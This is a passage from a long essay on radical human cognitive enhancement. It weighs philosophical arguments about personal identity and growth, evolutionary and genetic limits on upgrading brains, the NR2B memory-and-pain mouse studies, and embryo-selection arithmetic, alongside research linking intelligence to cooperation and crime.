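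The evaluative part holds up better. Davies connects it to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued for a bias in favour of the valuable things that already exist. You shouldn't smash a beautiful statue just because you could use the stone for a slightly more beautiful one. Most people feel this bias strongly in their relationships, and someone who would trade in her friends for better ones hasn't understood what friendship is. Agar ties his version to "species-relative values", things that are properly valuable to humans but perhaps not to other beings. Davies and Blackford both think he doesn't need this link. Davies imagines a young radical who fears she'll turn into a ruthless capitalist like her father. Ruthless capitalists are fully human, but she has a reason to resist becoming one because her present values matter so much to her.

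If Davies is right, the argument applies to some people more than others. Someone whose life revolves around her friends has a strong reason to be careful, while someone who dislikes who she is has very little reason. Even for the first person, a large enough benefit could outweigh that reason, and radical enhancement might bring a large benefit.

Cohen's bias can also count in favour of enhancement, and Davies lists Danaher among those who have used it that way. The argument is that refusing enhancement preserves our values only if everything else stays the same, and it won't. For example, a surgeon who has spent decades perfecting her skills might learn that her hospital plans to replace her with a more precise robot. She would lose the work that gives her life meaning if she stayed as she is, but she might keep it if drugs or implants steadied her hands and helped her absorb new research.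 Enhancement could likewise help citizens follow what increasingly automated governments are doing. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks doing nothing is automatically the conservative choice, but it supports only a rather limited kind of enhancement. The surgeon wants to go on being a surgeon, so an enhancement that left her bored by surgery would defeat its purpose.

### Bostrom's case for growing up

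Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argues that it could be good for most people to become posthuman. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity that greatly exceeds what any human can now reach without new technology. The general capacities are healthy lifespan, cognition, and emotion, which includes responding well to other people. One of his reasons for optimism doesn't depend on any particular picture of posthuman life. Posthumans would have an enormously larger range of possible lives than we do, so it would be odd if all the best ones were already open to us.

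Being turned into someone with a better life isn't necessarily good for you. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than an ordinary man called Bloggs, but if Bloggs had to lose his memories, goals and personality to become Haydn, he would no longer exist to benefit. Bostrom thinks enhancement can avoid this, and he lists the conditions under which the case that the person survives is strongest.

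| Bostrom's condition | What it would mean for Joan |
|---|---|
| The change adds or strengthens capacities without sacrificing old ones | She becomes brilliant and can still calm a frightened child |
| It happens gradually, over a long time | It takes years |
| She chooses each step freely and competently | She can stop halfway |
| The new capacities leave room to use the old ones from time to time | She can still enjoy a simple card game |
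| She keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions | She still wants the children in her care to do well |
| She keeps many of her relationships | She still sees her friends |
| The change fits her life story and her idea of herself | She can explain how the nurse became this person |

He thinks a change needn't meet all of these, because we shouldn't hold technology to a stricter standard than emigration, a new career or a religious conversion. He mainly compares becoming posthuman to growing up. Any test of identity strict enough to rule out becoming posthuman would probably also rule out a child becoming an adult, and nobody thinks growing up is a disaster for the child.

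These are sensible conditions for remaining the same person, but Bostrom explicitly sets aside the effects on society, and the conditions don't guarantee that the change is growth. Davies describes a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics. Over the years the work gradually pulls them apart, until their marriage is an arrangement for the benefit of voters. Neither regrets it, and they look back on their early love as naïve. But if they had foreseen this, they would have had strong reasons to avoid it. They could meet most of Bostrom's conditions and still lose something of great value.

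One problem with the condition about choice is that by the time Joan chooses the fiftieth step, the first forty-nine have already changed her. If they made her less attached to her friends, she'll worry less about a step that weakens the attachment further.

Bostrom's description of the early stages of enhancement shows where he and Agar disagree. The person he imagines watches less television and takes up the saxophone. Instead of spending weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends, he finds new friends who want to discuss more important things, and together they start campaigning for political prisoners. Bostrom says that by any reasonable criteria this person's life has improved. It probably has, though his old friends, who are in the same position as Joan's, may disagree. They have dropped out of the story by its second paragraph, while he is still within the ordinary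 human range.

Bostrom grants that if Mr Bloggs's deepest commitment is to his wife, and she very much wants him not to become posthuman, then it may be bad for him to do so. But he argues that most commitments aren't like that, and that greater abilities would help us carry out many of them better and more reliably. The new Joan would certainly be able to look after the children's money, but her friends are worried about whether she'll want to, which doesn't depend on her ability.

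Agar thinks growing up, too, is a bit tragic, and that we accept the loss because children gain the stable interests of adults. Someone who already has stable interests would be giving them up through enhancement. Davies agrees that stability is valuable but sees no reason why it has to come at the stage where humans now reach it. He imagines an endless beach that gets slightly better the further you walk. Some people will sit down at the entrance and some may walk forever, but most can pick a decent spot and stop, even if the choice is arbitrary. This works as long as the person still wants to stop, which a treatment could also change.

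Unlike a growing child, Joan also can't be guided by anyone who has been through the same change. Billions of adults have grown up already, and they can tell a child roughly what it's like and watch for signs of trouble.

### Reasons we can't understand

Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, gives this ignorance more weight than Agar does. He argues that the promise of a better posthuman life can't be a reason to pursue one, because we can't understand what is on offer. You can have reasons to try kite-surfing without knowing what it's like, such as that it's fairly safe, it looks fun and you enjoy risk. You can't give similar reasons for pursuing posthuman goods that are beyond your comprehension. Vaccari adds that a posthuman future would be the sum of countless people's choices, made for different reasons, so nobody who agrees to it knows what they're agreeing to.

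Bostrom's answer relies on Lewis's theory of value, under which those goods may already be among our values. Vaccari reports Agar's objection that posthumans might have a far better sense of smell and come to enjoy the scent of dog excrement, but it doesn't follow that we value that scent now, or that we should enhance our children so that they can enjoy it.

Vaccari's argument works well against the distant and indescribable benefits, but less well against the nearer ones. If Joan wants the treatment because it might help her find a cure for the disease that killed her mother, anyone can understand her reason. And if we can't understand posthuman life well enough to say that it would be good, we also can't say with confidence that it would be bad.

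The most useful part of the paper for Joan's friends is an example Vaccari takes from Allen Buchanan and colleagues. Cynthia has a great deal of empathy and emotional intelligence. She could have been an excellent social worker, but she is a con artist who uses these abilities to sell non-existent properties to vulnerable retired people. A treatment that made Joan much better at understanding what other people feel would look like moral growth in any test of that ability, but her friends couldn't tell from the result how she would use it.

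### Choosing a life you can't imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul explains in *Transformative Experience* (2014) why such choices are difficult even for someone who reasons perfectly. Some experiences teach you what something is like when you couldn't have learned it any other way, and some also change what you want. Having a first child often does both. Paul's best-known example is a chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say it's wonderful and that you can't understand until you try. But they are vampires now, so you can't tell from their enthusiasm whether the life would suit you as you are now.

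The usual way to make a decision is to estimate how good each outcome would be for you and how likely it is. Paul argues that in these cases you can't make the first estimate, because you don't know what the life would be like or whose preferences to use. She suggests choosing based on whether you want to find out who you would become.

That may be a respectable reason for Joan to have the treatment, but it doesn't justify her friends leaving her in charge of their children, since they would be taking the risk for the sake of her discovery.

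Blackford thinks it plausible that we can only choose by our present desires and values. This still leaves room for change, because most people's present values include some willingness to have their values change, which is what allows them to go to university or get married. He doubts that this willingness is enough for something as dramatic as radical enhancement, and he concludes that there is some reason to proceed in small steps, even for those who like where the steps are leading.

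### Giving every self a vote

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that neither the earlier nor the later self should decide alone. A person's past, present and future selves each score the possible lives, and she takes a weighted average:

value of a life = (past weight × past score) + (present weight × present score) + (future weight × future score)

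where the weights add up to 1. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 10, and that Joan reckons them as follows. Her past self is the young nurse she was at twenty-two. Her future self is a different woman depending on what she chooses.

| | Past Joan | Present Joan | Future Joan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the treatment | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Declines it | 7 | 7 | 6 |

If she favours the present, with weights of 0.2 for the past, 0.6 for the present and 0.2 for the future, the treatment scores 0.6 + 2.4 + 2.0 = 5.0 and declining scores 1.4 + 4.2 + 1.2 = 6.8, so she should decline. If she favours the future, with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the treatment scores 0.3 + 1.2 + 6.0 = 7.5 and declining scores 0.7 + 2.1 + 3.6 = 6.4, so she should have it. With the past weight fixed at 0.1, the treatment scores higher once the future's weight is above about 0.44.

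The scores are invented, but the calculation shows Joan what her decision depends on. Pettigrew doesn't claim that one set of weights is correct for everybody. Someone who will live with the result for fifty years might reasonably give the future a lot of weight.

One difficulty with using the method in a case like hers is that the scores have to be on the same scale, and it's unclear what it means for a mind very unlike ours to be as satisfied as we'd be at a score of 10.

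The other problem is more serious. Suppose the treatment instead turns Joan into a pod person, who is delighted and gives her life a 10. If the other scores stay the same, the second weighting would favour going ahead. The average counts a later self's satisfaction as evidence for a change, however the change produced it. If Joan gave less weight to future selves who have less in common with her, she would also discount a self who had changed because she learned something. Weighing the selves may be a fair way to settle a conflict between them, but we can't use it to tell which changes were growth.

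### The fully informed adviser

Ideal-adviser theories try to do this by bringing in a third person. In Peter Railton's version, from *Moral Realism* (1986), what is good for you is what a fully informed and rational version of you would want you to want if they were going to be in your position. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk because it reminds him of home. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A Lonnie who knew all the facts about his body would want the ordinary Lonnie to drink water. The test of reflective endorsement and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition rely on a similar idea.

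The theory is convincing about Lonnie because the adviser needs only one more fact, but an adviser on radical enhancement would need to know at first hand what it's like to live both as an ordinary nurse and as a mind that no nurse could understand. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody may be able to have all this knowledge at once. Having lived some lives changes how you experience others, so the adviser can't experience each one as a newcomer would. We also couldn't count on a fully informed adviser to have our interests at heart, since, as Sobel pointed out, such an adviser might see our ordinary condition much as we'd see life after severe brain damage and conclude that we'd be better off dead.

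Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), questioned whether the adviser would still speak for you. Taking in that much information would change the adviser's personality and motives as well as their beliefs. If the fully informed Joan wants things only because of what the information did to her character, it's not obvious why the actual Joan should defer to her. You could describe the adviser either as an idealised version of Joan or as someone else who used to be Joan.

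Given these objections, the idea still seems useful where the adviser differs from Joan mainly in knowing more, but less trustworthy where the adviser also cares about different things. Joan's new concern for pigs comes from facts about pigs, which she could show the old Joan. If she stops caring about her friends, it's hard to see what new fact she could point to. They were always slower than she is now, and the old Joan wouldn't have considered that a reason to stop caring about them.

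So one mark of growth is that the new Joan can explain a change by reasons the old Joan would have recognised. Another comes from Agar, who observes that the things adults lose interest in don't become completely meaningless to them. A woman who has given up a hobby can usually still see what she liked about it. If the new Joan no longer plays cards with her friends but understands why she used to enjoy it, she may just have moved on. She has lost something if she remembers those evenings but can't see why anybody would have wanted them.

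Neither mark is reliable alone. People's tastes in music change without any argument, and this seldom does harm. A brilliant talker can give reasons for almost anything, and the new Joan will be more brilliant than anyone who might judge her reasons. Her friends should probably give more weight to reasons they can check without her help.

### What people say they would refuse

In five experiments for *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked ordinary people which changes would make someone a different person, using imaginary cases such as a brain transplant or a pill that alters one part of the mind. People judged that moral traits mattered more than any other part of the mind. Memories came some way behind, with emotional memories and memories of one's own life mattering more than others. Perception and basic thinking mattered about as little as physical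 features.

People's attitudes to enhancement follow a similar pattern. *Preferences for psychological enhancements* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their traits. They were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) gives people's ranking of nineteen traits, with reflexes and rote memory as the least fundamental, mathematical ability near the bottom, and empathy and kindness at the top. The most common reason people gave for refusing was that they wanted to remain authentic.

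This suggests that many people would see Joan's treatment, which is advertised as a way to improve her intelligence, as no great threat to who she is. They would be assuming that a clinic can raise her intelligence without changing her kindness. The surveys list the traits separately, but nobody knows whether they're separate in the brain.

Wording can also easily change people's answers. When Riis and colleagues showed people advertising lines that described a drug as enabling their fundamental self instead of enhancing it, they became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones. People who thought an enhancement morally acceptable were more likely to want it legal, but their moral views didn't predict whether they would take it themselves.

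More people object when the enhancement is an implant. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about a computer chip in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Of those adults, 78% said they wouldn't want one and 20% said they would. Widespread use would be bad for society in the view of 56%, and only 13% thought it would be good. The survey took place more than two years before Neuralink put its first implant in a patient, so opinions may have changed. The question also doesn't separate objections to the enhancement from objections to brain surgery, so we don't know how many people would accept the same gain from a pill.

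A clinic can use surveys like these to learn which losses its patients most fear, and so what to examine most carefully before and after each step. The surveys also give a rough idea of how unusual the first volunteers would be, since only a fifth of those asked wanted the implant. But most people's intuitions about brain transplants may be mistaken, so a survey can't establish what makes someone the same person. It also can't show what an enhancement would do to anybody's kindness, because that requires evidence about how brains and characters change together.

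## What evolution and genetics say about upgrading a brain

Brains and characters have changed together before, during human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, and small inherited differences between brains kept appearing throughout. So if a clinic offers Joan a simple change that would make her far cleverer, her friends could start by asking why nobody is born with it.

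### Algernon's law

Yudkowsky (1996) proposed in *Algernon's Law* that any simple change that greatly raises human intelligence probably reduces the number of descendants people leave. If a mutation had made its carriers cleverer without any drawback, and being cleverer had helped them raise children, it would have become more common in each generation until everyone had it. A simple improvement that people still lack therefore probably has a drawback. The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes a mouse, and then a man, briefly brilliant.

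The law measures drawbacks only by their effect on how many descendants a person leaves. If the drawback is that a Stone Age woman would have starved in a bad winter, Joan can ignore it. But it might equally be epilepsy or a bad temper, and we can't tell which from the law.

Yudkowsky treated the law as an engineer's rule of thumb, like Murphy's law, and thought that people could get round it on purpose but not by accident. His own plan was to stimulate one brain system continuously from childhood, so that it took over neurons from its neighbours. He tentatively guessed that particular emotions call up particular abilities, and that unpleasant emotions call up the more powerful ones. Despair, for instance, might prompt people to work out what caused a failure. If he was right, a clinic could make a child very good at diagnosing failures by keeping her in something like despair, so an enhancement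 aimed only at thinking could change how someone feels all day.

### Parts that fit each other

By 2009 Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic. In an essay that year he argued that each part of the brain evolved alongside the other parts as they are, and works properly only while they behave in roughly the same way. He used Williams syndrome as a warning against comparing a chimpanzee's brain with a human's and concluding that an even larger frontal cortex would make people cleverer still. The syndrome results from a missing stretch of chromosome 7. People with it are extremely sociable, and as children they lack the usual fear of strange adults. They often talk fluently but struggle with arithmetic and simple problems about shapes.

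The anthropologist Terrence Deacon attributes this to the relative sizes of brain regions. The back of the cortex is smaller than usual while the frontal lobes are about normal, so frontal signals, including some social emotions, have more influence than they should. Another explanation is that these children get good at conversation because it's what they can practise, but that wouldn't explain their lack of fear. If Deacon is right, changing the relative size of two brain regions is enough to change how a child feels about strangers.

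Yudkowsky also expected upgrades to get riskier as they accumulate, because each one moves the brain further from the conditions its parts evolved in. If so, assuming a constant 1% risk per step is too optimistic. At that rate, Joan has about a 61% chance of getting through fifty steps unharmed. If the risk starts at 1% and is multiplied by 1.05 with each step, her chance falls to about 12%.

He also thought that small shifts in emotional balance could cause a slow drift in goals that step-by-step checks miss. He thought an examination the week after each step could also miss some kinds of madness, which might take longer to appear.

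Many biologists would say this picture overstates how fragile living things are. *Origin of cancer* summarises the work of the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano, who described robustness as a basic feature of living things. Organisms keep working when disturbed because they have spare parts, separate modules, and feedback that corrects errors. *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology* (Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner, 2007) starts from the observation that many of the biochemical quantities that drive cell circuits vary widely, so they can't be finely tuned. Everyday experience fits this view, since healthy people's brains differ considerably in size and most people can drink three coffees without a change in personality.

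But organisms are robust mainly against the kinds of disturbance their ancestors met. According to *An in silico analysis of robust but fragile gene regulation*, yeast tolerates mutations in single genes but becomes sensitive when several genes change at once, and a long series of upgrades would be more like changing several genes. Feedback that cancels harmful disturbances may also cancel helpful ones, so a robust brain may be harder to improve as well as harder to break. Robustness is a fairly good reason to expect Joan to survive one mild change, but her treatment involves many large ones.

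### When we might do better than evolution

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned the same reasoning into a test for any proposed enhancement: if this would be an improvement, why haven't we already evolved to be that way? Answering this question removes one reason for suspicion, and Bostrom and Sandberg think good answers come in three kinds.

Some evolutionary trade-offs have changed. The brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. When food was scarce, a bigger brain raised the risk of starvation, and a bigger head made birth more dangerous. People in rich countries now have plenty to eat, and surgeons can perform caesareans. A treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth in infancy might therefore have been harmful 50,000 years ago but beneficial today. Bostrom and Sandberg are more cautious about drugs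 that reduce the need for sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and its other functions may matter as much as ever.

People also want things that natural selection didn't favour. Suppose a drug makes people more compassionate. An unusually compassionate hunter-gatherer might have spared enemies who later came back, or helped people who never returned the favour, and so left fewer children. We might welcome such compassion in our neighbours. But Bostrom and Sandberg insist on identifying how the drug would have reduced reproduction. If nobody can think of a way, the drug probably does something important that nobody has understood.

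This answer should also discourage Joan's friends from trusting nature too much. Our ordinary level of kindness is roughly what helped our ancestors leave descendants, which may be well below what would be best for everyone. Bostrom and Sandberg mention a theory that sociopathy persisted because exploiting others is an advantage as long as few people do it. Natural selection would have linked cleverness to decency only where this helped people reproduce.

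Finally, evolution couldn't have made some improvements. No mutation can build a silicon chip, so the absence of chips from our heads isn't evidence that a chip would do harm. Other improvements require intermediate steps that make things worse. We might be healthier without an appendix, for example, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so gradual shrinking may never get rid of it. Evolution is also slow. A mutation that improves reproduction by 0.1% takes about 230,000 years to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population.

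Bostrom and Sandberg admit that an enhancement can pass this test and still fail, because there may be more than one reason why we didn't evolve it. The test works best for a single, well-understood change. It would be hard to apply to a treatment that altered Joan's memory, speed and wiring at once, because her doctors would need a separate answer for each change and another for the combination.

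### Mice with better memories

Researchers have tested one simple upgrade in animals closely enough to find a benefit and, later, a drawback. It involves the NMDA receptor, a protein on brain cells that responds to the chemical messenger glutamate. The receptor opens only if glutamate arrives while the receiving cell is already active, so it detects when two things happen together, which is central to learning. The receptor can contain either of two parts, NR2A or NR2B. Zhuo (2009), in *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain*, notes that the current through the receptor fades three to four times more slowly with NR2B than with NR2A. Young animals have a lot of NR2B, but NR2A replaces much of it as they grow up.

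In 1999 Tang and colleagues engineered mice to keep making extra NR2B in the forebrain as adults. *Both Genetic and Environmental Changes Can Enhance Learning and Memory* (Flinn, 2016) describes how the mice performed.

| Test | What the altered mice did |
|---|---|
| Recognising an object they had seen before | Still remembered it up to three days later, when ordinary mice had forgotten |
| Remembering a cage or a tone that had come with a shock | Froze more than ordinary mice an hour, a day and ten days later |
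| Learning that the cage or tone was now safe | Stopped freezing sooner |
| Finding a hidden platform in a pool of cloudy water | Were faster in the third and fourth sessions, after which ordinary mice caught up |

According to a news report by Leff at the time, the altered mice remembered objects four to five times longer than the others. Wang, Cui and colleagues later improved memory in rats in the same way, as they describe in *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression* (2009).

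A drawback emerged two years after the first results. In *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001) found that the altered mice reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly to injury and inflammation. After an injection of formalin, an irritant, they differed from ordinary mice in the last phase of the response. After a different irritant, they were still more sensitive to touch on the third day, according to *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*. The spinal cord had no extra NR2B, so the difference came from the brain. A second line of altered mice showed the same difference, so an accident of breeding is unlikely to explain it.

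Zhuo reports that long-lasting inflammation also raises NR2B in a pain-related part of the brain in ordinary mice, and that blocking NR2B there with drugs reduces the pain. So the enhancement seems to have strengthened a process that normally makes pain persist. The brain areas that handle pain also learn, and a receptor that helps a mouse remember an object may also prolong its pain.

These experiments fit Algernon's law but don't prove it, because nobody measured how many descendants the animals would leave in the wild. Some of the benefit also seems to have been available without altering genes. In a follow-up study, Tang's group put some mice in a large box with tunnels, toys and a wheel for three hours a day. After two weeks, ordinary mice matched the altered ones on the fear tests. On object recognition they matched altered mice that had lived in plain cages, though altered mice that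 had also used the box did best of all. The ordinary mice's own NR2B had risen by 250%. Part of the extra gene's effect may have been to compensate for living in a dull laboratory cage.

What Joan's clinic finds will depend on what it tests. Tang's group tested learning and found an improvement in everything they looked at, so anyone who had stopped there would have concluded that the upgrade had no downside. If the clinic tested only Joan's memory, it could miss that her back now hurts for months after she strains it, and people in constant pain are often less patient. None of these experiments tested whether the mice treated each other any differently.

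### Ways to raise intelligence

In his overview, tsvibt dismisses most current methods, including smart drugs, brain training and better sleep, as far too weak for the strong amplification he wants. He takes the following methods more seriously.

| Method | Who could have it | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting or editing genes before conception or birth | Someone not yet born | Getting the altered cell to develop normally |
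| Editing genes in an adult brain | Joan | Reaching enough cells without damaging their DNA |
| Signalling molecules that restore childlike learning | Joan | Unknown side effects, and connections that may have gone for good after childhood |
| Transplanting new neurons | Joan | Growing good ones and getting them to connect, besides risky surgery |
| Electrodes that link brain areas, or two brains | Joan | Electrodes that kill more neurons than they record |
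| Brain emulation | A copy of Joan | A higher risk of value drift than the other methods |

tsvibt is confident only about the method at the top. He puts an optimistic ceiling of two or three standard deviations on adult gene editing, because many of the relevant genes do their work in childhood and have since switched off.

A woman who grew from an edited embryo has no earlier, ordinary self who could have approved the change or whose values she could keep or lose. Her parents and neighbours can ask only whether she is safe. They have one advantage over Joan's friends, because they could get to know her as she grew up, while her abilities were still developing.

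### Fifty IQ points

Researchers predict a trait from DNA with a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants. tsvibt's estimate starts from scores that explain slightly more than 12% of the variance in IQ between people. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* supports this figure. Its score combined variants linked to intelligence with variants linked to education, and explained 12% of the variance in general ability at age 25 but almost none in infancy.

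The correlation between a score and a trait is the square root of the share of variance it explains. The square root of 0.12 is about 0.35, which tsvibt rounds down to a third. So each standard deviation added to the score should add about a third of a standard deviation to IQ:

gain in IQ points = 15 × correlation × standard deviations of selection

Ten standard deviations of selection then give 15 × ⅓ × 10 = 50 points.

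An average child would end up with an IQ of about 150. That is very clever, but if IQ follows a normal curve, more than three million people alive today are at least as clever. Reaching the seven standard deviations above average that tsvibt wants would take about 21 standard deviations of selection at the same rate, much better polygenic scores, or parents whose genes already predicted a high IQ.

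The correlation probably also overstates the effect of editing an embryo. If people with high scores tend to have more money and more books, their scores will predict their children's IQ partly because of those advantages at home, which editing wouldn't provide. *Life without sex*, a genetic study of sexlessness, notes that scores for traits connected with social status predict differences between families better than differences within them. Comparing siblings removes much of the problem, since they share a home and chance decides which of their parents' variants each one gets.

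Fletcher, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis*, report that sibling comparisons typically shrink a score's association with a trait by more than half. If the correlation falls by half, tsvibt's 50 points become 25. This correction is approximate, because Fletcher and colleagues also found that sibling comparisons generally fail to isolate the direct effect of genes and have biases of their own. The usual statistical adjustment for ancestry doesn't solve the problem either. In *Within-sibling attenuation of polygenic risk score accuracy*, which used British data, stronger adjustment didn't consistently narrow the gap between predictions for strangers and for siblings.

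The calculation also extends a straight line far beyond the ordinary people researchers fitted it to. On the normal curve, about one person in 10^23 would score ten standard deviations above average, so nobody ever has. The line assumes that each variant adds the same amount regardless of which other variants a person has. That assumption seems to work well enough within the range they studied, but the yeast experiments are a reason to doubt that it works everywhere.

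tsvibt could fairly reply that farmers have done this kind of thing for a long time. Modern meat chickens grow several times as fast as those of the 1950s, mostly because of selective breeding, so a trait can move far beyond its old range. He could add that selection pushes out harmful mutations only up to a point, so everybody carries some, and removing them may be one of the few improvements with no hidden cost. This is the best argument for the genetic route, because every variant involved already exists in healthy people. But many of those chickens have trouble with their legs.

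### Traits that come along

Breeders call this kind of side effect a correlated response. Selecting for one trait moves every other trait that shares its genes. The size of the movement depends on the genetic correlation, which measures how far the genetic influences on two traits coincide and runs from −1 to 1. If the traits are equally heritable, and we measure both in standard deviations, then

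change in the other trait = genetic correlation × change in the selected trait

Suppose, for illustration, that a psychiatric condition affects 1% of people and has a genetic correlation of 0.2 with IQ. Selecting children to raise their average IQ by 3.3 standard deviations would then raise their average liability to the condition by 0.66 standard deviations. In the usual model, people develop a condition when their liability crosses a threshold, which for a 1% condition is 2.33 standard deviations above the population average. That threshold would be 1.67 standard deviations above the selected children's average, and nearly 5% of them would cross it. If the correlation were −0.2 instead, about one in 700 would. Selection for intelligence could therefore make some conditions several times more common and others much rarer.

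*Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* gives some idea of which problems these might be. Teenagers whose polygenic score for autism was one standard deviation higher than a sibling's had general ability about 0.1 standard deviations higher at sixteen, or about 1.4 IQ points. Siblings with higher scores for schizophrenia did worse on spatial tasks at nineteen. Only the autism link survived a correction for the number of tests, so the schizophrenia result may be chance. These associations are between a score and an ability, so we can't put them into the formula as genetic correlations. The autism link suggests that a generation selected for intelligence would also differ from its parents in how it deals with people. That needn't alarm anyone, since autistic people aren't especially dangerous and many are scrupulously honest.

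In the study of children's cognitive development, the score for general ability also explained up to 2% of the variance in behaviour problems. This is negligible among ordinary families. But the square root of 0.02 is about 0.14, so if the relationship stayed linear, ten standard deviations of selection would change behaviour problems by up to about 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move a typical child past roughly nine out of ten others. The 2% doesn't show the direction of the change, so she could be better behaved than most of them or worse. Sibling comparisons would probably shrink the estimated effect too, but selection this strong can turn a negligible link into a large difference in character.

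A single gene can also have mixed effects. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of the APOE ε4 variant, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but reduces diarrhoea in childhood and may protect the developing brain. Removing it to prevent dementia might do some harm early in life.

The obvious remedy is to select for several traits at once and accept a smaller gain in IQ. tsvibt thinks designers could make a child disposed to be exceptionally healthy and sane. That may be feasible for common diseases, because researchers have studied them in very large numbers of people. It's harder for traits like keeping promises when doing so is against your interests. A genetic score is only as good as the measurements it's based on, and it's unclear how anyone would measure this trait in half a million people.

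### What people can do now

Parents who use IVF can already choose among their embryos, and by 2025 American companies such as Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were selling predictions of embryos' intelligence and disease risk. The gains in intelligence are small. The best of ten embryos scores about 1.54 sibling standard deviations above the average of the ten, and the standard deviation among siblings is only about 0.7 of that among strangers. With tsvibt's correlation of a third, the gain is 15 × ⅓ × 1.54 × 0.7, or about 5 IQ points. With half that correlation it's less than 3, and many couples have fewer than ten embryos.

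Going much further would require editing many variants, or repeating selection over several generations of cells in a dish before making a child. tsvibt estimates that repeated selection could provide more than ten standard deviations of selection for very roughly $100,000, if somebody learns how to get cultured cells through the division that produces eggs and sperm. He thinks the main bottleneck is epigenetic. A cell needs the right chemical marks on its DNA to grow into a healthy baby, and nobody fully understands how to put them there.

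Germline editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that future generations can inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists almost unanimously condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. He was trying to disable one gene, whereas raising IQ by tens of points would mean changing hundreds of variants, most of which have tiny effects that researchers know only roughly.

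For an adult like Joan, the closest precedent is medical. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with a gene editor designed for his particular mutation. But that treatment also made a single correction, in the liver, which takes up the injected particles far more readily than the brain does.

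## What people of unusual ability and memory are like

Nobody can yet edit an adult's brain to make her smarter, but we can compare people who already differ in intelligence. If smarter people were colder, or cared less about the people around them, Joan's friends would have a reason to worry. Psychologists usually report such comparisons as correlations, and most of those below are around 0.2 or smaller. At 0.2, differences in ability account for 4% of the variation in the other trait, so you could predict very little about how someone would treat you from her IQ.

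### Cooperation and trust

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos ran experiments with 792 students for *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016). In the main experiments, they used a reasoning test to sort students into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups, without telling them, and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma within their own group. In each round, each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After every round, there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner.

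Defecting gains two points immediately but loses more later if the partner stops cooperating. Two players who always cooperate can expect 48/(1 − 0.75) = 192 points each. A player who defects in the first round, and meets defection from then on, can expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125.

Both kinds of group cooperated about equally often at first. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the more able groups but stayed at about 40% in the less able ones. Much of the gap arose because players in the less able groups were more likely to defect just after a round in which both players had cooperated.

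Self-interest, rather than kindness, seems to explain this. The two kinds of group agreed about equally that they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50%, cooperation was low in most of the abler groups too. The abler players had apparently seen more clearly when the threat of retaliation made cooperation worthwhile. If the new Joan can get whatever she wants without her friends' goodwill, this kind of reasoning will no longer give her a motive to keep it.

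On the other hand, when abler and less able people played together, everyone's earnings rose and ended up similar, so the abler players don't seem to have exploited the rest. But these players didn't know each other's intelligence scores, whereas Joan and her friends will all know who is cleverer. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, found that players cooperate less when they know each other's scores, because higher scorers trust lower scorers less. In a game where the players had to agree on whose favourite outcome to choose, some abler players tried to force their own.

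Studies of trust between strangers are more encouraging. In an experiment with about a thousand trainee lorry drivers, Stephen Burks and colleagues (2009) let one player send money to another, who could send some back. Drivers with higher IQs sent more. As recipients, they returned more to people who had trusted them and less to people who hadn't.

### Crime and coldness

Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, compared the scores of 700,514 Swedish men on cognitive tests at conscription with their criminal records up to 2009. Among the full brothers in the sample, the 6.6% with a conviction for violence had scored about 0.7 standard deviations (roughly 11 IQ points) lower than the others.

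Part of this difference comes from family background. When Frisell and colleagues compared full brothers who had grown up together, the coefficient linking ability to conviction shrank from −0.19 to −0.10, more than test error could plausibly explain. A rough calculation from their figures gives a conviction rate of about 5.5% for men of average ability. For men one standard deviation above average, it gives about 2.5% using the coefficient for all men and about 3.7% using the coefficient for brothers.

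These records are of limited use to Joan's friends. They include only people whom the police caught, and cleverer offenders may be harder to catch. They also leave out fraud, and a friend who has given Joan control of his savings would worry more about fraud than assault. The Swedish test put every man with an IQ above about 126 in the highest of its nine bands, so it can't distinguish a bright student from von Neumann.

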